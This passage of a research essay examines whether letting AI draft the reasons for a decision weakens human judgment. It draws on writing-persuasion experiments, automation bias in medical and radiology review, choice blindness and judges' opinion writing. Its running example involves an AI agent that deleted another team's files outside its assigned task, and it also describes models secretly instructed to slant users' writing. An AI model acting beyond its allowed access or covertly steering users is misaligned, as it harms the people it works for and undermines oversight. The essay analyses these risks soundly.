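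Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers a different explanation. People who have no firm view on something may work out what they think from what they have just said or done. For example, someone who has written that social media isolates people might conclude that they believe it.

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. People who write something they don't believe can relieve the discomfort by starting to believe it. In the standard test, people write an essay against their own position. Those who felt free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

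Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 participants and asked most to write arguments for a university policy they opposed, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded some of these students that taking part was voluntary and told others to begin. A third group wrote about other topics the university might look into.

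The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their attitudes (*d* = −0.03). The 1983 experiment that the researchers adapted had reported a very large effect (*d* = 2.40) with ten people per group.

Arguing for the policy did make students more favourable to it. Those who wrote in its favour, though free to refuse, ended up supporting it more than students who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). Most of the laboratories had also surveyed students at least a week earlier. Since then, support had risen by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale among students who argued for the policy and by 0.47 among the others. Those who argued for it still opposed it firmly, with an average score of 2.6. The effect of writing the essay is about as large as the shifts in the 2023 co-writing experiment, so those shifts may come less from AI than from writing one side of an argument.

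In Vaidis and colleagues' data, students who argued against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But those who felt worse while arguing for the policy ended up less favourable to it, so the discomfort probably didn't cause the change in attitudes. The researchers take the discomfort as evidence against self-perception, which involves none, but self-perception remains possible. So does self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves with arguments they came up with.

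*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a defense of the older research, analyzes the same data but groups students by how free they said they felt instead of by the instructions they received. It finds that perceived freedom did affect the link between essay and attitude. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign how free students felt, and a student who was less opposed to higher fees might have felt freer while arguing for them. *When Replication Fails*, a reply from the replication's side, points out that many dissonance studies were too small to be reliable.

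The explanations matter because they predict different effects from a finished draft that supports a decision someone has already made.

| Explanation | Predicted effect on a person who signs a finished draft |
|---|---|
| New information | The draft changes their view if it contains facts or arguments they lacked, which may be an improvement |
| Easier recall | Reading the draft is enough to change their view, and listing arguments for the other side should help to undo the effect |
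| Self-perception | The effect is weak while they think of the text as the model's, and stronger once they have rewritten it as their own |
| Dissonance | There is little effect while the draft agrees with them, but it may be harder to change course after signing |

If the self-perception explanation is right, putting the model's reasons into one's own words could make them more convincing to the person doing the editing. That would be awkward, because people often treat heavy editing as proof that a decision-maker has taken responsibility for a draft. The co-writing experiments can't settle whether the explanation is right because, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan, the team didn't design them to identify the mechanism.

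### People who have already taken a side

In their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. This was sensible for their purposes, but it is the experiment's main weakness as evidence about decide-first workflows, where deciding first is supposed to protect the reviewer.

At the end, participants reported what they had believed before the task. The assistant had shifted these recollections too, by about 14% of their typical spread. This effect is small, but it suggests that a reviewer's memory of what they had decided before reading the draft isn't fully reliable. A note made before reading the draft is therefore stronger evidence than a later claim such as "I was going to say seven days anyway."

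The second Williams-Ceci experiment comes closer, because participants had given their opinions weeks earlier and still shifted. Having answered a question before therefore doesn't protect people completely. But a survey answer commits people to very little, and after several weeks many participants may have forgotten theirs. A reviewer who typed "suspend" under their own name a minute ago probably remembers that decision and feels more committed to it. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, a reasonable habit that these experiments didn't test.

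In the 2023 experiment, a hidden instruction at the start of the text wasn't enough to keep GPT-3 on its assigned side. When a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, the suggestions followed the participant's argument. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even then, when the model completed a sentence the participant had begun, the result supported the intended side only 62% of the time. The model's tendency to follow the writer's argument may be more relevant to decide-first workflows than the experiment's main results.

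An ordinary writing assistant has no such instruction. If it behaves like GPT-3 did, it will mostly continue arguing for the side the writer has already taken. In a decide-first workflow, the person tells the model which side to argue. If people drift towards the position a text takes, a text that supports their own position should make them more confident rather than change their minds. This is only an inference, because the researchers built their assistant to prevent such reinforcement.

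Participants in the 2023 experiment also had little at stake in their essays, since they received $1.50 and had no reason to worry about the consequences of being wrong. A reviewer who may have to defend a suspension to an angry developer might read more carefully, but having forty other cases that afternoon could prevent it.

The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted. A brief shift is enough to affect a decision that a reviewer signs within the hour, but the shift would have to last much longer to affect how they handle a similar case next month.

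### Models without a hidden slant

These experiments used models secretly instructed to favour one side, which most organisations would not do when setting up a drafting tool. Two studies from 2026 used ordinary models, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants decided how much to use it, and about half of those with access generated little or none of their text with it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more likely to let the model write for them, which could explain the increase even if the model didn't change anyone's position.

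Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found something closer to the opposite. Of the studies here, theirs comes closest to testing a decide-first workflow. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the person's own paragraph. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Other people then rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

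Readers judged the people behind the AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for people whose own paragraphs conveyed relatively little confidence, but by fewer than 3 for those who already sounded confident. A hesitant reviewer's memo may therefore sound as certain as anyone else's, leaving whoever hears the appeal unable to tell that the decision was close.

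The effect also depended on how much the writer had supplied. Averaged across all the scales, readers' impressions changed by about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, and by 5 or 6 when it had a full paragraph. The reviewer who typed "Deleted files outside its task" had supplied something like a single bullet point.

The writers could have toned the text down, but they edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. One explanation is that the AI expressed their view better than they had, and about half of those who preferred its version said it reflected their opinion better. A paragraph that sounds more extreme isn't necessarily less accurate, since people can understate their opinions in writing.

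But most writers told Röttger and colleagues that they would dislike AI making their political views seem more extreme. A pop-up message telling them that AI tends to do this still made them no more likely to edit. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured a different outcome, attitude shifts, and used a different kind of model, but their warning also failed.

In a follow-up study, adding 113 words telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help much either. Apparent extremity increased by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The increase fell to 3.4 points when the researchers generated several paragraphs and used separately trained models to pick the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%, which suggests that people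 like some of the qualities that make the text misrepresent them.

AI made people sound more neutral in the happiness study and more extreme in Röttger's, perhaps because a model hedges when it isn't given a position and argues firmly when it is. Röttger's writers always gave the model a position, while some heavy users in the happiness study let it write the whole essay. If this explanation is right, asking a model what to do about the agent would produce a cautious memo, and telling it to justify a suspension would produce one more certain than the reviewer. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their topics, models, countries and measures. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same question with and without a stated position.

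In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A version of Claude told to correct only the grammar made the claim sound more certain by removing just the word "perhaps".

The same paper has some evidence from professional decisions. About 21% of the peer reviews at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 were AI-generated. Their scores averaged a full point higher than those in human-written reviews, and they gave less weight to clarity and significance. A peer review is a decision with written reasons, so it resembles the suspension case more than an essay about happiness does. But nobody assigned reviewers to use AI, and those who used it may have been less demanding anyway. The scores also don't show whether a reviewer chose a score before the AI wrote the review or took it from the review.

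A firmer text can affect other people even if its author's opinion stays the same. When Röttger and colleagues showed the paragraphs to almost 8,000 new readers, the AI-assisted ones moved readers' opinions about 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed impressions of the writer most, but there was no reliable difference where it had changed them least. Readers also trusted the AI-assisted writers with slightly more money in a game with real payments.

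These results show how writers come across and how readers respond, not whether the writers became more certain. Röttger's writers rated their agreement before the AI wrote anything, so asking them to rate it again after they approved the text would be a simple way to find out.

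## Checking a finished draft: what reviewers change and what they miss

Premise 3 of the delegation argument is that the person will notice and correct any departure from what they decided. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study rarely edited the AI's paragraphs, but nobody had planted mistakes in them, so leaving them alone may have been reasonable. A fairer test needs drafts with known faults and readers whose job is to find them.

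Someone writing a suspension decision has to decide how long the suspension should be, while someone checking a draft that says "suspended for seven days" only has to decide whether seven days is acceptable. If a reviewer would accept any length between three days and three weeks, they would approve whichever length in that range the model chose. The draft could then change the suspension by up to 18 days without the reviewer approving something they disagreed with.

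Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to object to. The memo in the suspension case didn't mention the agent's permissions, so the agent went back to work with the same ones. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have needed their own list of what the memo should cover, and making that list is much of the work of writing the memo.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors and omissions. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of commission, the person accepts something wrong the machine produced, such as "limited harm" when the harm was serious. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem the machine missed, such as the agent's permissions.

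### Doctors' replies to patients

Some hospitals now give doctors AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through online portals. The doctor can edit the draft or write a new reply, and is responsible for whatever they send. Many drafts are only about 50 words long, so checking them should be fairly easy.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox in which four of the AI drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

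These figures suggest that in roughly a quarter of cases, the doctor edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that the reviewer caught a draft's errors. The patients were invented, though, and doctors might be more careful with real ones.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, examined how GPT-4 drafts affected doctors' advice. Six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, both on their own and by editing the drafts. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts also contained more patient education and less direct action than the doctors' own replies.

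The replies that doctors wrote with AI help resembled the AI drafts more than they resembled the doctors' unaided replies. This can change the advice a patient gets even when every sentence in the draft is true. For example, a doctor working alone might have told a patient to come in today, while the draft instead explains what the symptom can mean. A doctor checking that draft won't find a false statement to correct, and may send it without telling the patient to come in.

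### Drafts in working hospitals

Clinicians seem much less willing to accept AI drafts in real hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that 162 clinicians at Stanford used the available drafts for an average of 20% of their replies. Hu and colleagues' review includes another hospital system where clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low use in live pilots and a nearly universal need for edits.

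*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed figures, from 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies. Of those, 43% kept more than a tenth of the draft's text, which is about a quarter of all replies. When clinicians kept a draft, they usually kept most of it, with a median word overlap of 86%.

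The 43% may overstate how thoroughly clinicians rewrote the drafts. On the measure that gives the 86%, replies that supposedly kept less than a tenth of the draft still had a median overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies clinicians wrote from scratch.

In one of the Dutch replies, the open point was when a patient who had caught norovirus should send in a stool sample, which is similar to the question of how long the suspension should last. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor changed this to four and added that a high result might call for further tests. Three weeks was at least as plausible as "seven days" for the suspension, but this doctor had a view about the right interval.

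*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives similar examples from San Diego. In one, the draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose of a drug that had helped the patient lose weight. The doctor kept the draft's pleasantries word for word, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a concern that the dose was fairly high and asked what the patient thought. In another, the draft mentioned a possible X-ray for elbow pain, and the doctor explained why an examination should come first.

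These doctors rewrote the medical advice and left the courtesies unchanged, as premise 3 predicts. But they were specialists in the subject, often writing to patients they knew, and a few published examples can't show how typical this was.

Checking the drafts also took time. In San Diego, access to drafts increased the time doctors spent reading before they began a reply by about 22% and the length of their replies by 18%. The Dutch clinicians took a median of 153 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft and 157 when they wrote from scratch. At Stanford the drafts saved no time either, but clinicians reported a lower workload, so checking may feel easier than composing even when it takes as long.

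Doctors may rewrite so much because the drafts often cover the right topics but lack the right details. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from three small language models with replies that paid clinicians had written to the same messages. Without special guidance, the drafts covered about 74% of the clinicians' themes, such as medication or follow-up, but only 26% of their specific content. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

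A draft like this can look complete because it mentions nearly every topic, but omit the question whose answer would have changed the advice. The figures probably exaggerate the drafts' faults, since two good doctors would also write different replies. Larger models may also do better. But the figures still show why checking for false statements isn't enough.

### Why doctors can rewrite so much and still miss errors

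The hospital studies mostly measured how often doctors used drafts, how long they took and how many words they changed. Biro and colleagues measured how many known errors reviewers missed. A doctor can heavily rewrite most drafts and still miss most of the errors in the ones that seem good enough to keep.

In a live system, doctors can throw out drafts that are obviously unhelpful. The drafts they keep are likely to be fluent and plausible, so any remaining errors will tend to be hard to see. The low rate of use protects patients by keeping many drafts out of the replies, but it is weak evidence of how well doctors check the drafts they use.

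A rough calculation shows how much this protection might be worth. Suppose doctors keep a substantial part of the draft in 25% of replies, as in the Dutch hospital, that 7% of drafts are dangerous, as in Chen's experiment, and that doctors miss two thirds of the errors, as in Biro's. The share of replies containing a dangerous error would then be

0.25 × 0.07 × 0.67 ≈ 0.012

or about one in 85. If doctors started every reply from the draft and kept much of it, the share would be 0.07 × 0.67, or about one in 21.

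The three numbers come from different hospitals, models and kinds of error, and doctors probably discard dangerous drafts more often than safe ones, so neither result is a forecast. But the comparison is relevant to decide-first workflows. The San Diego doctors could easily ignore the drafts, which they hadn't asked for. A reviewer who has asked a model to write up a suspension wants to use the draft, so protection will depend much less on reviewers ignoring drafts and more on their checking them.

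### Missed findings in radiology

Radiology allows a stricter test because researchers can often establish what a scan shows and compare that with the radiologist's report. It also provides the best evidence on omissions.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

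False alarms did not cause the same harm. In another 14 cases the tool marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool but only 21% without it. Readers can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but they have no reason to look again when the tool misses something.

Eye-tracking showed that readers looked a little less at the cancers the tool had missed, but their gaze settled only about 6% fewer times per second. That seems too small a drop to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have seen the suspicious area and assumed it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. If so, telling reviewers to read a draft more slowly would do little to help them catch what it leaves out.

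Readers don't always reject an AI's false statements. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms and saw a deliberately wrong AI rating for 12 of them. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

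The difference may be that Dratsch's AI supplied a conclusion, while the tool in the 2026 experiment mostly suggested where to look. A draft memo is closer to Dratsch's AI, since it supplies conclusions and arranges the facts around them. Experience reduced automation bias in Dratsch's experiment, but the bias remained large. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar result from a 2026 study in which researchers manipulated the AI's output. The rate of automation bias was 41.7% among the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% among the most experienced.

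Neither experiment used written drafts. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) did, and its results are more reassuring. Three readers reported on chest scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, or about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

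However, the totals don't show how many of the planted errors the readers caught. The researchers had built the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, so the drafts also contained many correct findings that a reader might have missed alone, and these could have offset the planted errors that readers missed. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or invented, which drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones.

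The largest study of drafts in live use also found no harm. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with the same number written before they had the tool. The drafts made them about 15% faster. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had involved AI, and found no difference in accuracy or the number of omissions.

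This is good evidence that drafting with AI doesn't have to make professional work worse. The radiologists also edited the drafts substantially. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. The correction counts are less informative, because they include only the errors someone noticed. The review also measured average quality, which can stay level even if people check badly when the AI is wrong.

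Using the mammography figures, suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Overall detection stays the same if the AI raises readers' detection rate for the other 90% by 3.6 points. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade, but premise 3 would still be false, because that premise is about whether people correct the draft when it needs correcting.

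Another encouraging result comes from *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which junior radiologists in China reported on 296 patients with or without AI drafts. Experts gave the AI-assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others, and the juniors wrote them 18% faster. A senior radiologist then revised every report before anyone used it, a second check that the reviewer in the suspension case didn't have.

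AI drafts can also raise confidence. In a study led by a company that makes an AI drafting tool, seven radiologists rated their confidence on a three-point scale, averaging 2.63 with AI drafts and 2.27 without (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025, *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*). With the drafts, they also agreed more often with their colleagues about which acute problems were present (86% against 63%).

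The extra confidence was justified if the drafts made the reports more accurate. The study compared each radiologist with a consensus of the other radiologists, some of whom had seen an AI draft for the same scan. People who start from the same draft will tend to agree, even where it is wrong. The rise in confidence could therefore be partly due to the drafts reinforcing the radiologists' views, and the study's results can't separate that effect from a real gain in accuracy.

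### Editing a text and feeling that it is one's own

How much people edit depends partly on how well the draft reads. Hazra and colleagues asked researchers to edit abstracts for a hypothetical conference and gave them incentives to get the abstracts accepted. When participants didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-generated ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-generated text more readable.

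Telling participants which abstracts were AI-written removed most of this difference, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. Reviewers were about equally willing to accept abstracts from either source, so editing the AI text lightly may have been sensible. But readability is a poor guide to whether a memo has the right duration or facts.

People can also feel that an edited text is theirs when much of it isn't. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some alone. For others, they listed the details, received a draft from a model and spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves.

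Participants' edits moved the texts away from the model's style and towards their own, but by the researchers' measure the texts were still closer to the model's. Participants nevertheless thought the edited texts were as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone.

The result is a reason not to treat reviewers' statements that a memo reflects their thinking as proof that it does. They may sincerely say yes because they have worked on the text and nothing in it seems foreign any more. The comparison is limited, since style matters less in a suspension memo than in wedding vows, and a reviewer can adopt a model's phrasing without adopting its reasons.

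### Choice blindness

Psychologists have found that people sometimes defend answers they never gave, an effect called choice blindness. The version most similar to signing a draft involves altered text.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 volunteers in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. Some volunteers saw general principles and others saw issues then in the news. The survey was rigged so that when the volunteers turned the page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing versions with the opposite meaning. Their ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite.

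The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out and explain some of their answers, two of which were now reversed. The volunteers missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Premise 3 fails here even though the volunteers had stated their views in advance and the altered text contradicted them. The reviewer who signs "seven days" has a harder task, because that number doesn't contradict anything they had decided. A single added reason is also probably easier to overlook than a complete reversal of one's position.

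However, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion about adopted reasons. The volunteers thought they were looking at their own answers, whereas the reviewer knows that a model wrote the memo. They were also answering a survey, with nobody's files or job at stake. And they made up their own arguments for a position that someone had switched, while a signer keeps the same position and gets the arguments from the model. A closer test of the suspension case would leave the decision unchanged, add a reason to the memo, and check whether the signer later gave that reason as their own.

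The experiment does show that a fluent explanation isn't proof that the person had those reasons when they decided. If the agent's developer appeals and asks why the suspension was seven days, the reviewer may give a good answer that they thought of only when asked.

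## Judges' accounts of writing as a test of a decision

American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they have decided who should win, start setting out the reasons, and find that the reasons don't support that result. If this happens often, premise 4 of the delegation argument is false, because people who write their own reasons will sometimes change their decisions.

### What judges say happens

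Judges differ in how much they claim for writing as a test of a decision. Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made a modest claim in *Some Open Questions on the Work of State Appellate Courts* (1957). In a passage that Re quotes, he said he knew no better test of a solution than "its articulation in writing, which is thinking at its hardest". He was describing how useful writing is, not how often it overturns a decision.

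*Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects several later statements. Frank Coffin, a federal appeals judge, wrote in a 1980 book that writing constrains judging. Alvin Rubin, another federal judge, went further in his 1981 review of Coffin's book. He said that most judges have decided to affirm or reverse a ruling, then found that they couldn't write an opinion for that result "in acceptable professional form".

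Patricia Wald, who joined the federal appeals court in Washington in 1979, made the strongest claim. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), she says that the "true test" of a result comes when the judge reasons it out on paper. In her experience, it was "not so unusual" for a judge to change the rationale, or even the result, while writing the opinion.

Wald was describing published opinions, which can take weeks or months to write. In unpublished decisions, courts often explain a "preordained result" within hours, which she thought was a very different process, "inviting no backward looks or self-doubt". A reviewer who decides to suspend an agent and has a memo a minute later is working more like a judge writing one of these quick explanations.

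Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, gave two explanations of why writing tests a decision in a 1995 article that Oldfather quotes. The first is that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, because writers who read their own text start to wonder how other people will react. Posner also thought that many writers find out what they want to say only by writing it, and that this "link is lost to the judge who does not write". The first explanation requires only a text to read, which an AI can supply, but the second requires the judge to write it. Posner (2013) still held that opinion writing "cannot be divorced from decision making".

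Mixon (2026), a lawyer who is now a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, gives the fullest description of composing in *The brief on my desk is good*. He recalls rewriting one paragraph of a brief four times. On the fourth try, he had to add a clause he hadn't planned, and in it he stated a weakness he had been working around for two weeks. He realized that "the argument I thought I had is not the argument I have" and started the brief again.

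Judges may credit writing with some changes of mind that other work caused. Thomas Baker, a legal scholar whom Oldfather quotes, says a tentative vote may not survive "record reading, legal research, and opinion drafting". A judge who reread the record without writing anything might find the same problem with the vote.

These judges are all American, and American courts rely unusually heavily on writing. English judges have traditionally given their reasons aloud, mostly without a prepared text. Oldfather attributes the difference partly to the size of the United States and its early shortage of trained barristers. English judges' decisions are no less legitimate, so writing can't be essential to good judging. Perhaps the useful part is having to explain a decision to someone, which a reviewer could also do by talking with a colleague.

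### Justice Kennedy's change of mind

One unusually well-documented switch occurred in *Lee v. Weisman*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether public schools could have clergy lead prayers at graduation ceremonies. *Justice's Papers Reveal Surprises On Key Education Cases* (Walsh, 2004) describes the switch using the papers of Justice Harry Blackmun, which became public five years after his death.

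The Court heard the case in November 1991. At the justices' private conference, Anthony Kennedy voted with four colleagues to allow the prayers, which meant overturning two lower courts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist assigned him the majority opinion. On March 30, 1992, Kennedy wrote to Blackmun that his draft reversing the lower courts "looked quite wrong", so he had rewritten it "to rule in favor of the objecting student".

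The switch turned a 5–4 majority for the prayers into a 5–4 majority against them. Blackmun was now the senior justice on the winning side, so he could choose who wrote the opinion. One of his clerks advised him to leave it with Kennedy, although the clerk said of Kennedy's draft that "you wonder how it can be so long and say so little". According to Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004), the justices exchanged further ideas before the Court issued the opinion on June 24.

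Kennedy's letter is better evidence than a judge's later recollection, because he wrote it at the time and gave the draft as the reason. But in the lines that Walsh quotes, Kennedy doesn't say what was wrong with the draft. He might have found a flaw in the argument, or he might have disliked the conclusion once he saw it in print. It's also unclear how much of the draft a clerk had written, and a judge could say that a draft "looked quite wrong" after reading someone else's work.

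He also had a reason to explain his change of sides tactfully, and blaming a faulty draft was a comfortable way to do it. He and Blackmun had traded harsh words three years earlier in a case about religious displays, and the letter promised close attention to Blackmun's criticisms.

Kennedy switched in another major case that year. CBS News' *Roe Almost Overturned In '92* reports that he "got cold feet" when the Court was ready to effectively overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its ruling legalising abortion. By that account, he switched because of nerves rather than drafting. So he might have changed his mind about school prayer even if someone else had written the opinion.

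The case also can't show that writing improves decisions, since four justices still thought Kennedy's original vote was right.

### Why Supreme Court votes change

Supreme Court justices vote once at conference and again when they hand down a decision. Political scientists call changing sides between the two votes "fluidity" (*Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court*, 1996). *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) finds that justices often changed position in major cases between 1934 and 1936.

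Many of these changes had little to do with writing. Some justices on the Hughes Court followed a norm that those who lost the conference vote should accept the majority's judgment. *Inside the Taft Court*, which uses the justices' docket books from the 1920s, therefore distinguishes decisions that were unanimous at conference from those that became unanimous because dissenters gave in.

Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, tested several explanations for why justices switched their votes between 1969 and 1985. They found that most switches were strategic, made to get the legal policy the justices wanted. Wald describes similar behavior on an appeals court, where a judge who dislikes a result may accept it if the opinion avoids a rationale the judge dislikes even more. Uncertainty about the issues, the explanation closest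 to an opinion that "won't write," accounted for the switches Maltzman and Wahlbeck studied only in limited instances.

Even an exact switching rate would be a poor measure of how writing affects a decision. It would include switches caused by this bargaining, and switches by justices who only read the draft, since one justice writes for the Court and the other eight read. If one of those eight changes sides because the argument is weak, that is evidence for the value of reading a draft critically, which a reviewer can still do when an AI writes it.

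A switching rate would also miss cases in which the winner stays the same but the reasons change. Oldfather thinks writing changes the reasons more often than it changes the winner. For example, a court might reject an injured person's claim because the defendant wasn't negligent, or because the injured person was negligent too. The defendant wins either way, but the two rulings give different guidance to everyone else.

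Oldfather uses the example to answer an older view that deciding and justifying are separate processes. The legal philosopher Martin Golding compared judges to the chemist August Kekulé, who thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing in front of a fire. Where the idea came from doesn't matter if experiments support it, and similarly an opinion can justify a judge's hunch. On Golding's view, it also shouldn't matter who writes the opinion, as long as the argument is sound.

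Oldfather replies that courts decide on a rationale as well as a winner, so "the decision is not complete until the justification is complete". If so, premise 1 fails whenever the rationale is still undecided. The same applies to the suspension. The reasons "it left its assigned folder" and "it destroyed another team's files" both support suspending the agent, but an engineer who reads the first might tighten the agent's permissions, while one who reads the second might only restore the files.

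### From a missing link to a different decision

Writing can change a decision only if it exposes a gap in the reasoning, the writer notices it, and the writer then revises the decision instead of hiding the gap.

Suppose the reviewer in the suspension case writes the memo alone and begins a sentence with "A suspension will prevent further deletions because". The agent will return with the same permissions, so the reviewer has no good way to finish the sentence. One reviewer might notice this and restrict the permissions, while another might write "because it allows time for review" and keep writing.

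Writing an opinion doesn't guarantee that a judge will deal with a problem, even one that everybody on the panel knows about. Wald says that a judge trying to hold a narrow majority together will often leave out an issue on which the panel disagrees, or dismiss it with a stock phrase about other arguments not meriting discussion.

| What has to happen | The reviewer writes | A clerk writes | A model writes |
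|---|---|---|---|
| The gap shows | The reviewer can't finish the sentence | The clerk can't finish the sentence | The model may finish it smoothly |
| Someone notices | The reviewer, while composing | The clerk, who can tell the reviewer | The reviewer, if the finished sentence looks weak, or the model, if it reports the problem |
| Someone changes the decision | The reviewer | The reviewer, if the clerk is persuasive | The reviewer, who must reopen a matter that looks settled |

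Re expects AI to make such dead ends rarer, but he accepts that judges will still sometimes find that an opinion "wouldn't AI-write" and will then change the result or the rule. This could happen if the model's best argument for a suspension is obviously weak.

Some invented numbers show what a test of this kind is worth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 provisional decisions are wrong. People who write their own reasons get stuck on half of the wrong ones and on 5% of the right ones. They then finish 905 texts, and 50 of those defend a wrong decision:

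50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%

If a model can write a convincing text for all 1,000 decisions, 10% of the finished texts defend a wrong decision. Managing to write the reasons used to be modest evidence that a decision was sound, but it is no evidence when the model can do it for every decision.

In this example, writers also get stuck on 45 correct decisions, almost as many as the 50 wrong ones. If they reversed every decision they got stuck on, they would end up with only five more correct decisions. Sometimes the difficulty comes from the writer rather than the decision. Willis Van Devanter, a Supreme Court justice in the 1920s, was notorious for writing slowly, and *Inside the Taft Court* examines a long-held suspicion that the chief justice often relieved him of writing his opinions.

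A reviewer can tell the model to stop and flag any point where the grounds don't support the decision, which would restore some of the test that writing provides. Researchers could measure how well this works by giving models decisions with known gaps in their grounds and counting how often they flag a gap instead of filling it.

### How representative the stories are

Judges are more likely to remember an opinion that forced them to change sides than the hundreds that came out as planned. A judge who writes 30 full opinions a year for 20 years and changes the result in six of them has done so only 1% of the time, but still has six examples to recount. Rubin's remark that most judges have had the experience would be true even if each of them had had it only once.

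Judges are even less likely to remember wrong decisions that were easy to write, because nothing made them suspicious. They also have a reason to like the claim, since it suggests that legal reasoning keeps them from just picking the side they prefer.

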